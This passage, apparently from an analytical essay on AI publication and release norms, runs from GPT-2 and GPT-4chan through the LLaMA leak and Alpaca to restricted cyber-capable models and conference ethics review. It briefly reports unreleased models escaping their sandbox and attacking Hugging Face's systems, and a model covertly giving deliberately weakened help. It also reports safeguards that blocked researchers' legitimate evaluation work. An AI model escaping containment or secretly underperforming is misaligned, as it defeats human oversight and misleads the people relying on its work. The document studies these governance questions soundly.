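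Those people still need a solution that works and that others will adopt. A social media company could cheaply install a detector centrally, but the detectors of 2019 made too many errors to use alone. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also discard the samples it would catch. The Grover team found that the remaining samples were harder to detect, unless the detector was also trained on many of them. The other proposal, teaching the public to distrust what it reads, is slow and may lead people to distrust true reports too.

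The paper and the samples probably helped defenders more than attackers, and the full model's weights probably helped attackers more, but the model was too weak for either effect to be large. OpenAI's delay deprived researchers of some months of access and prevented little harm that anyone can identify. The delay was reasonable in February, when nobody knew how people would use the model, but harder to defend by August, when several groups could build it.

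The framework needs changes before it can apply to general AI that escapes its makers' control, because that may happen through carelessness, without an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that the main defence against accidents is to fix the technology itself. This gives researchers a reason to delay publication until they have fixed it, but the approach works only if somebody knows how.

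### Why software security is a poor model

Both sides in 2019 borrowed their arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker, waits for a fix, and then makes the flaw public. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from this practice. Gokaslan pointed out that the wait is often only about a month and asked why OpenAI needed several. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce and now chief executive of Recursive, first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to make them available, as in information security.

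Publishing software flaws works well because attackers can often find the same flaws on their own, programmers can usually correct them within weeks, the correction removes the problem completely, and computers install it automatically. Little of this is true of AI that imitates people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change.

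The assumption had already caused trouble outside AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. This was normal in computer security, but locksmiths called it irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively infer that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this, so it is best taken as a reason to examine each case, not as a general argument for secrecy.

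### Norms proposed afterwards

Some developers immediately followed OpenAI's example. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model. Zellers wanted a more democratic process, in which researchers would upload a small version of a risky model and reviewers would vote on whether to release the rest.

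The most developed proposal came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, which had begun working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. In 2021 it made six recommendations. Researchers should discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers and help make such discussion normal. Laboratory heads should review possible harms early in a project and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should consider harms in peer review, with a separate process for the riskiest papers. The advice about praise directly addresses Leahy's complaint, since it would give a careful researcher some of the credit that usually goes to whoever publishes first.

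Conferences adopted parts of the recommendations, but the Partnership is hard to credit for this because NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work in 2020, a year before the recommendations came out. The proposals that would have changed careers made less progress. No major university is known to give weight in tenure decisions to papers that candidates delayed or withheld for safety.

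*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering findings. Britain's AI Security Institute now tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it never released those of its next model, GPT-3, which it offered through a paid service in 2020. The service gave OpenAI more control over misuse but also a product to sell, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether it was withholding the weights out of caution or for commercial reasons. Leahy reacted by helping to found EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working to make AI research open source.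 In 2021 EleutherAI released a model about four times the size of GPT-2. This did not greatly contradict Leahy's earlier position, since he had argued for taking time over a release and not for permanent secrecy, but even he had not made his restraint over GPT-2 a general rule.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman found that some people still recommended staged release but that nobody had settled how long the stages should last. She thought substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Jack Clark, who had helped make the GPT-2 decision and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that someone can be right about a future danger and badly wrong about when it will arrive. Willison reported in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that training a model of GPT-2's class by then cost about $20, or 1/2,500 of what it had cost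 at Brown.

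## Released and withheld models, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 EleutherAI released a language model that anyone could download and retrain. A year later Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, retrained it to imitate the users of a racist message board, and hundreds of people in the field signed a letter condemning him. Later disputes concerned far more capable models, some of which could break into widely used software by 2026. Several of the same academics took part in both the early and later disputes, and they never agreed on who should decide what to release.

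### GPT-4chan

Kilcher trained his model, which he called GPT-4chan, on more than three million threads from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. He then used it to run bots on the board without disclosing that they were bots, and within a few days they had written over 30,000 posts. On 3 June 2022 he published a video about GPT-4chan and put the model on Hugging Face, where developers share models. It was downloaded more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022). By then, several people had posted copies elsewhere.

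Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher there, circulated their letter on 21 June. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Thomas Dietterich (Liang and Reich, 2022). Liang and Reich condemned what Kilcher did with the model more than its release. They accepted that somebody might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to learn to detect it, but said that posting hateful text in bulk while deceiving its readers met no test of reasonableness.

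They also conceded that the field had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models, so Kilcher could fairly ask which rule he had broken. A month earlier, Liang and Reich had suggested a way to develop norms in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a review board for research access to large models. A scientist would submit two or three pages on the planned research, its possible harms and how to limit them. At least three reviewers, one of them from the model's developer, would assess the proposal. The developer would still make the final decision, but everyone would see when it overruled the board. Norms would develop case by case, much as courts make law. The board would not have reviewed Kilcher's project, because it would handle requests to developers and he had started from a model that was already public.

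He argued that nobody had named a concrete harm from GPT-4chan that people couldn't have caused with existing models. He had kept the bots' code private, and most websites require users to log in, which would have stopped bots like his. He also said that users of that board expected bots and foul language. Some supporters thought he had raised awareness of a real problem. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* defended him as a lone researcher facing a mob.

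Kurenkov, who signed the letter, replied that a lack of proven harm after a few days means little, and that a model already tuned for hate speech saves an abuser work. He agreed that the model could help researchers detect hate speech. But Kilcher could have sent it only to researchers who asked, as he offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations. Kilcher had consulted Hugging Face before the release, and the site's feature for restricting access was not ready.

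Kilcher had first meant to write a paper about whether people could tell the bots from humans, so the project began with something like a research question, but he dropped the paper and later called the project a prank. Being the first to object was much riskier than signing a letter with 359 other people. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the AI safety researcher who raised the alarm, received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

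### LLaMA leaks

In February 2023 Meta tried the compromise Kurenkov had recommended. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the model. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

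Vetting becomes much less effective as the number of recipients grows, so Meta could have lost control of its model even if it vetted every applicant competently. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with four research groups in 2019. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with four recipients and over 99% with a thousand.

In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked Meta how it had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse (Hawley, 2023). Meta still moved towards more openness, offering the weights of Llama 2 to the public in July with conditions on their use.

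### Stanford builds Alpaca and withdraws the demonstration

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) counts five doctoral students and three faculty members, including Liang, on the team. The team wanted academics to be able to study the faults of systems like ChatGPT, which was difficult because no easily accessible model was nearly as capable as the companies' closed ones.

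The team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used them to prompt one of OpenAI's models to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500 (Stanford CRFM, 2023). They then made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. In blind comparisons, the students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

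The comparison was small, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. The $600 figure also left out what Meta had spent on LLaMA and OpenAI on its model. Even so, Alpaca showed that a university group could copy much of a commercial model's behaviour by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation if the public can use the model.

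The team restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited building competitors with its output, and the safety measures were inadequate. They recognised that publishing the recipe would help people with bad intentions, but thought it would also prompt defensive work. They argued that releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk once the recipe was public.

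The Alpaca team also opened a public demonstration, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden watermark in the text. Alpaca stated falsehoods fluently, for example that Dar es Salaam was the capital of Tanzania. The team took the demonstration down within about a week. TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* quoted a Stanford spokesperson, who gave hosting costs and inadequate filters as the reasons and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose.

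The training data and code stayed public, as AI Business' *That Was Fast* confirmed. The team later published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which let anyone with LLaMA reconstruct the model. Closing the demonstration kept out users with no technical skill. But the demonstration was the only form of Alpaca with a filter and a watermark, and people who wanted to misuse the model still had what they needed to build it without those safeguards.

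### The marginal risk framework

Kilcher and the Alpaca team argued that a release should count as harmful only for what it adds. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The procedure judges marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Liang was again a co-author. The procedure has six steps, applied here to an invented case in which a developer wants to release the weights of a model that writes convincing product reviews.

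| Step | Fake reviews on a shopping site |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how | Dishonest sellers would post fake reviews |
| Estimate the risk without the release | Sellers already submit 100,000 fakes a month, by hand or with existing models |
| Assess existing defences | Filters stop 90%, so 10,000 appear on the site |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Trials suggest 120,000 submissions and filters that stop 88%, so 14,400 would appear |
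| Ask how easily people could defend against the addition | Checking purchase records would raise the share stopped to 91%, so 10,800 would appear |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | If submissions doubled to 200,000, then 18,000 would appear even with the new check |

The marginal risk is 4,400 extra reviews a month with the old defences and 800 with the new check. If submissions double, it is 8,000. Blaming the release for all 14,400 reviews would include 10,000 that would have appeared anyway. Defending the release by pointing only to those 10,000, as Kilcher more or less did, skips the later steps.

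Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research could not establish how much open models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was a fair criticism of researchers who had tested what an attacker could learn from a model but not what the attacker could find in a library. But people who favour a release can easily mistake weak evidence of added risk for evidence that the added risk is small.

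The baseline also changes with each release, because people judge a new model against the tools that already exist. Measuring only the increase since the previous release has the same weakness here as it had with GPT-2. If ten releases in a row each increased the number of fake reviews by 10%, the site would end up with 2.6 times as many. A developer can catch this cumulative increase by also comparing the new total with the total on a fixed earlier date.

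The framework is even harder to apply to a catastrophe. Fake reviews happen every month, so the shopping site can measure them and correct a bad estimate. There is no comparable data on civilisation-scale disasters, and a developer who underestimates that risk may not get a chance to improve the defences afterwards. The framework can still help make people's assumptions explicit, but it can't supply the missing data.

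### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could secure their own systems. They used the model through online services and did not receive its weights. Anthropic charged for access but committed up to $100 million in credits. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

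None of the launch partners was a university, but two academic teams had their tests run on the model. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

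The other test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were co-authors. According to the paper, the academics designed the benchmark and methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access and helped with some experiments. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials.

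Liang and colleagues had called this arrangement developer-mediated access in 2022. It gives a company close control, but it creates a bottleneck and doesn't suit research in which one surprising answer leads to the next question. Lee and Brumley could check what Anthropic had done with their test, but they would have had to go back to Anthropic to test a new idea on the model.

Results from ExploitGym and ExploitBench suggest that Anthropic had a real danger to manage. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of ExploitGym's 898 known flaws. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 managed 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 120, so a competitor was not far behind on this test. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program in 21 of 41 cases. The only other model to gain full control did so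 in two cases, using special software.

### How academics responded

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by security researcher Bruce Schneier and University of Toronto professor David Lie, said Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had given the public too little information to judge by. They asked how often the model raised false alarms, and argued that about 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. Engineers who understand hospital equipment or industrial controls, for example, would know where to look for flaws that Anthropic's staff would miss. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil society.

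Anthropic answered part of this in May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws that the model had found in open-source software and rated as serious. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. With only about one false alarm in ten, the model is very useful. But Anthropic chose which figures to publish and when, which is what Schneier and Lie objected to.

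Other researchers worked around the restriction. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) turned six of the publicised flaws into a repeatable test of whether a model can find them again. Such work can show that some of Anthropic's examples can be reproduced without Mythos Preview. But a flaw is easier to find when you know there is one, so success on these tests is weaker evidence that a public model could have made the original discoveries.

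One reader of the essay asked how much worse abuse would become once professors shared the model with their graduate students. Meta's experience with LLaMA makes this a reasonable worry, but Meta had given researchers the model's weights. A professor who uses a model through an online service can share a password, but the company can cancel it and watch for misuse. Academic access through such a service carries much less risk than LLaMA's release to researchers did.

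### A model its makers could switch off

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems screened each request, and requests that seemed to involve hacking, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were broader than it would have liked. Scientists lost some legitimate uses because the weaker model answered most biology and chemistry questions, and only a small number of life science researchers were to get a version without that restriction.

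Independent evaluators had trouble too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model. On one programming benchmark, this happened every time. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse.

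On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone in order to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing the safeguards, but considered the problem minor. It later restored both models, but any scientist using them in an experiment that June had to stop.

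People who support open weights can point to that week. A researcher who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. They can also inspect its internal workings, retrain it, and publish an unflattering result without asking permission. Kapoor and colleagues include faster science, greater transparency, and giving more people a say in how models behave among the benefits of open models.

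People who oppose releasing the most capable models can cite the events of the same week. Anthropic thought the government was wrong, but if the danger had been serious, the order would have contained it within hours. No government could have contained a danger from LLaMA that way. Kapoor and colleagues accept that developers of open models cannot withdraw access or monitor use. Safeguards that run on a company's computers do not come with downloaded weights, and users can retrain a model to stop refusing requests.

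A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back a released one, which favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. This argument is much weaker for models that resemble ones already in circulation, because releasing them adds little danger and still brings most of the scientific benefit. Many questions about how language models work can be studied without the newest system. However, some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models, and scientists have the least independent access to those.

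### How much time withholding buys

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that software makers could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also delayed publishing details of the flaws. The conventional wait is 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anthropic disclosed the flaw's existence after the repair and promised to publish the full technical analysis later.

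This was a mistake in a program, so programmers could correct it. Staged disclosure would be harder if AI found a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method, because everyone who used the method would have to replace it. The delay might need to last years, and the idea might be short enough to leak in a sentence.

Even ordinary repairs went slowly, and flaws had become easier to find than to fix. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If those 75 repairs took the six and a half weeks since the April announcement, maintainers would fix about 330 flaws in 200 days at the same pace. Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900. The real number of repairs should be higher than 330, because Anthropic knew its count missed some repairs and expected the pace to increase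 as the 90-day deadlines approached.

Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. At that lag, withholding a model's weights in April would keep comparable skills from becoming freely available until October or November. The gap is shorter on general benchmarks, where Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed ones by about three months.

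These gaps describe typical progress, but Epoch AI concluded from newer tests that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, so others might take longer than usual to match it. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also added about 150 organisations to the project, many of them in power, water and health care.

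A six-month delay is useful when defenders know what to fix and can finish much of it in that time, which covers two full 90-day disclosure periods. Nobody has an equivalent list of repairs for an AI that might escape human control, so the delay helps only if researchers use it to learn something they would not have learned otherwise. Withholding one model also does little to slow the spread of its methods, which other laboratories may find themselves.

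### Caution or commercial advantage

Companies have other reasons for secrecy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to current and former staff. They said the company was especially reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. One former researcher said that being unable to publish ruins a researcher's career.

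An embargo of this kind could unintentionally reduce risk because it withholds methods, which fall under what Bostrom calls idea hazards and which restrictions on finished models don't cover. But a company protecting its reputation also has a reason to withhold evidence that its model is unsafe, which outsiders need more than almost anything else it could publish.

Outsiders usually can't see why a company has withheld a model, so commercial secrecy makes safety warnings less informative. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a company always withholds the dangerous ones. If it also withholds a tenth of the harmless ones, a withheld model has a 71% chance of being dangerous. If it withholds four fifths of the harmless ones for business reasons, the chance is only 24%, up from 20% before the announcement. A sensible reader would then learn almost nothing from the company's warning,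 even if it was sincere.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* instead describes the hidden limit as one on distillation. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03% of traffic and said the restriction avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's terms. After protests, Anthropic made the limit visible and apologised.

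The secrecy was especially bad for science because a researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was wrong or the model's help had been made worse on purpose. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who had welcomed a short delay for GPT-2, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify a monopoly.

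One argument for the restriction is safety, since AI that helps build better AI could start the runaway process that Jeff Clune described in 2019. But a company worried about that process would have reason to limit its own use too. Whatever the company's motive, restricting only other people's use slows its competitors.

The restriction on Mythos Preview is easier to explain by caution. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, and Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, were among the first to get access. Anthropic also said that stronger safeguards would end the restriction, and it released a similar model once it believed it had them. The company may still have benefited commercially, because fear of a product also publicizes it. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before releasing Fable 5.

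Independent testing would reduce the need to guess at motives. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and its findings did not depend on anyone's view of Anthropic's intentions. But Ticong (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would also have left the final decision to the developer, but the developer would have had to overrule outside reviewers in public.

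## Ethics review at universities and AI conferences

In the United States, academics usually have to submit a plan to a university committee before interviewing twenty students about their sleep, but usually not before trying to make a learning algorithm more general, even if somebody could later use the algorithm to build a dangerous system. Most university AI research therefore becomes public without anyone assessing whether it adds to catastrophic risk, although most researchers in Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey favoured pre-publication review of potentially harmful work.

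### What institutional review boards leave out

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that approves research on human subjects. Federal rules require such boards because of past abuses, such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Training a neural network on public text does not legally involve human subjects, so many boards decline to review it, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021).

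Even if a study involved human subjects, its ethics review would not cover catastrophic risk. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a board weighs a study's risks against its benefits, which include the importance of the knowledge gained. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as one of those risks. It may therefore count the value of the knowledge (K in the inequality applied to Jeff Clune's work) but not the harm that people could do with it (Δp × L).

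Suppose a team trains an AI system to persuade people by having it argue with 200 volunteers. The ethics board would check that the volunteers had consented, that their data was secure and that nobody would be unduly distressed. It would not consider how a government, or the system itself, might use that skill.

There is a good case for this exclusion. Without it, a committee could block a study of welfare or crime because its members disliked the policies the results might support. Boards also have some latitude in practice. They commonly consider risks to people who are not subjects and to their communities, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a paper from an advisory committee to the US health department. This practice could cover a volunteer who infects a neighbour during a vaccine trial, but it does not cover a method that a stranger misuses ten years later.

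### Laws that exempt research

American secrecy policy also leaves most university research unrestricted. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985) describes a widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries would restrain the open exchange of science. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The products of federally funded fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the research (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*). Stanford's guidance, *Fundamental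 Research* (2021, updated May 2025), still relies on the directive's definition.

NSDD-189 restrains only the government, so universities can still review their own research. But it gives them a reason to keep that research publishable, because fundamental research is exempt from many export controls. Universities often refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, so they might also reject a funder that wanted the right to withhold a hazardous result. Classification is a poor substitute for review, because officials would have to learn of the result before publication, and foreign laboratories could still discover it themselves.

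The European Union's AI Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts "research, testing and development" on models not yet on the market or in service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox without human direction and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had a similar incident. MLex (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether the exemption covers tests in which a model escapes its sandbox.

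The European Commission said a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. He argued that the risk arises once the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that gets out. The Commission also requested information from more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act.

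The Commission's reading would bring some company testing under the law but change little for universities. A group that trains a model in its own laboratory, studies it and publishes a paper would still normally be exempt. This exemption is reasonable if AI does harm only when people deploy it, but an AI that escapes human control could do harm during an experiment.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

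Since neither IRBs nor these laws examine the wider effects of most AI research, the task has fallen largely to conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. The instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that one page barred reviewers from rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another allowed them to reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

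Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers but only 2% for papers on applications. It was 11% for purely academic papers and 7% for purely corporate ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

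Most authors therefore made some attempt, and the requirement seems to have changed what they wrote. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any potential for harm in their abstract, introduction, discussion or conclusion, one mentioned it and one discussed it. In 2020, 80% of NeurIPS statements contained the word "negative" or a synonym. The comparison is rough, because the word count includes statements that deny any negative effects, and highly cited papers may differ from the rest. But the change is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

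Birhane and colleagues also looked at how authors justified their projects. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society, and authors usually appealed to the needs of other researchers. Of the papers, 96% promoted performance as a value and 77% promoted novelty. The authors may well have been curious, but they wrote for reviewers who rewarded a better score or a new method, and a paragraph about possible harm would have taken up scarce space.

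Few authors seem to have used the 2020 statements to discuss catastrophe. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of them and described 11 kinds of impact, none of them catastrophic. Efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30% of the statements, and authors often treated it as good in itself. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and employment in 6%. Some authors wrote that their method only improved on existing ones, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse AI. That may be true of each paper, but a field can become dangerous through thousands of small improvements.

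Habit may explain some of the optimism. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that public funders also ask applicants about the impact of their work, but their wording focuses on benefits. A scientist who has spent years telling funders how a project will help society may answer a conference's question the same way. Researchers also spent little time on their statements, with most spending less than two hours in a survey of about 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite.

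### From statements to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead completed a checklist, mostly about good scientific practice, which asked whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. That discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for the new requirements, but authors could use it for experiments.

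NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without it before review, though according to NeurIPS (2025) authors need not include a section called "broader impacts". The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook covers the "broader societal and environmental impact" of submissions. The version adopted in 2023 listed injury and death, security failures, discrimination, surveillance, deception and environmental damage among possible harms. It did not name catastrophic risk, though a reviewer could raise that risk under safety.

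ICML has required an impact statement since 2024. For papers with only the usual consequences of machine learning research, its template provides a sentence stating that there are many, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can comply by copying this sentence without considering the consequences of their work. The instructions do not mention catastrophic risk.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

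Reviewers at these conferences can also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which gives them more influence than a statement does. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) asked whether such flags change the research. They studied ICLR because it publishes its reviews and rejected papers. Reviewers there flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

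The team found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and searched for later public versions. They confirmed later versions of 446 papers, then compared the part of each paper that had caused concern with the same part in the later version.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly to the wording | 153 | 34% |
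| To the methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Reviewers at the next conference would not normally know about the earlier flag. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern remains.

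The 83% of papers without a substantive change should not all count as failures. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. Authors may also ignore technical criticism after a rejection, and Nishi and colleagues did not measure how often. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip". The study also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the largest effect a flag could have.

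By the time a conference rejects a paper, its authors have usually finished their experiments and have often already posted the paper on arXiv. Even a firm rejection therefore often cannot keep a hazardous method private, though it can deny the paper prestige.

### Why computer scientists seldom look ahead

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 said that considering such consequences was important, but none did so routinely without being required to. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 could describe unintended consequences of their own research.

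Many did not know when to start, whom to consult or how much checking was enough, and none had used the existing tools for the purpose, such as card sets that prompt designers to consider a technology's effects. Some relied on an IRB application, and one thought unintended consequences fell "under the same jurisdiction". Doctoral students assumed their advisers had already screened a project for harm, and several professors assumed ethics courses had prepared the students to do it.

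The interviewees also blamed the pressure to publish. One said researchers do not want to stop and think about consequences because they want to keep going and get results. A full professor said junior academics lacked the time and "oxygen" to consider such questions. These complaints support the idea that academic careers discourage attention to harm. Nathan and Hyams's interviews supported it less directly, since most of their interviewees thought academic incentives were sound.

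Many interviewees thought their own work was too preliminary or too well-intentioned to do harm, but none could say when it would be advanced enough to need checking. One had worked on computer vision that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was "kind of why they were funding us".

Do and colleagues relate these answers to a 1936 essay by Robert Merton on why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Besides ignorance and error, Merton listed an "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so much that they do not consider other results. Do and colleagues connect this with the need to publish or be promoted, but curiosity could have the same effect. Interviewers cannot easily separate these motives, because a scientist who hurries to finish an experiment may want both to learn the result and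 to publish it.

The study was about harm in general, only nine of the 20 interviewees worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all did applied research. It therefore cannot show what theorists of general AI think about extinction. But if researchers rarely look for ordinary harms that have already happened to them, they are unlikely to look unprompted for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Stanford ties grants to review

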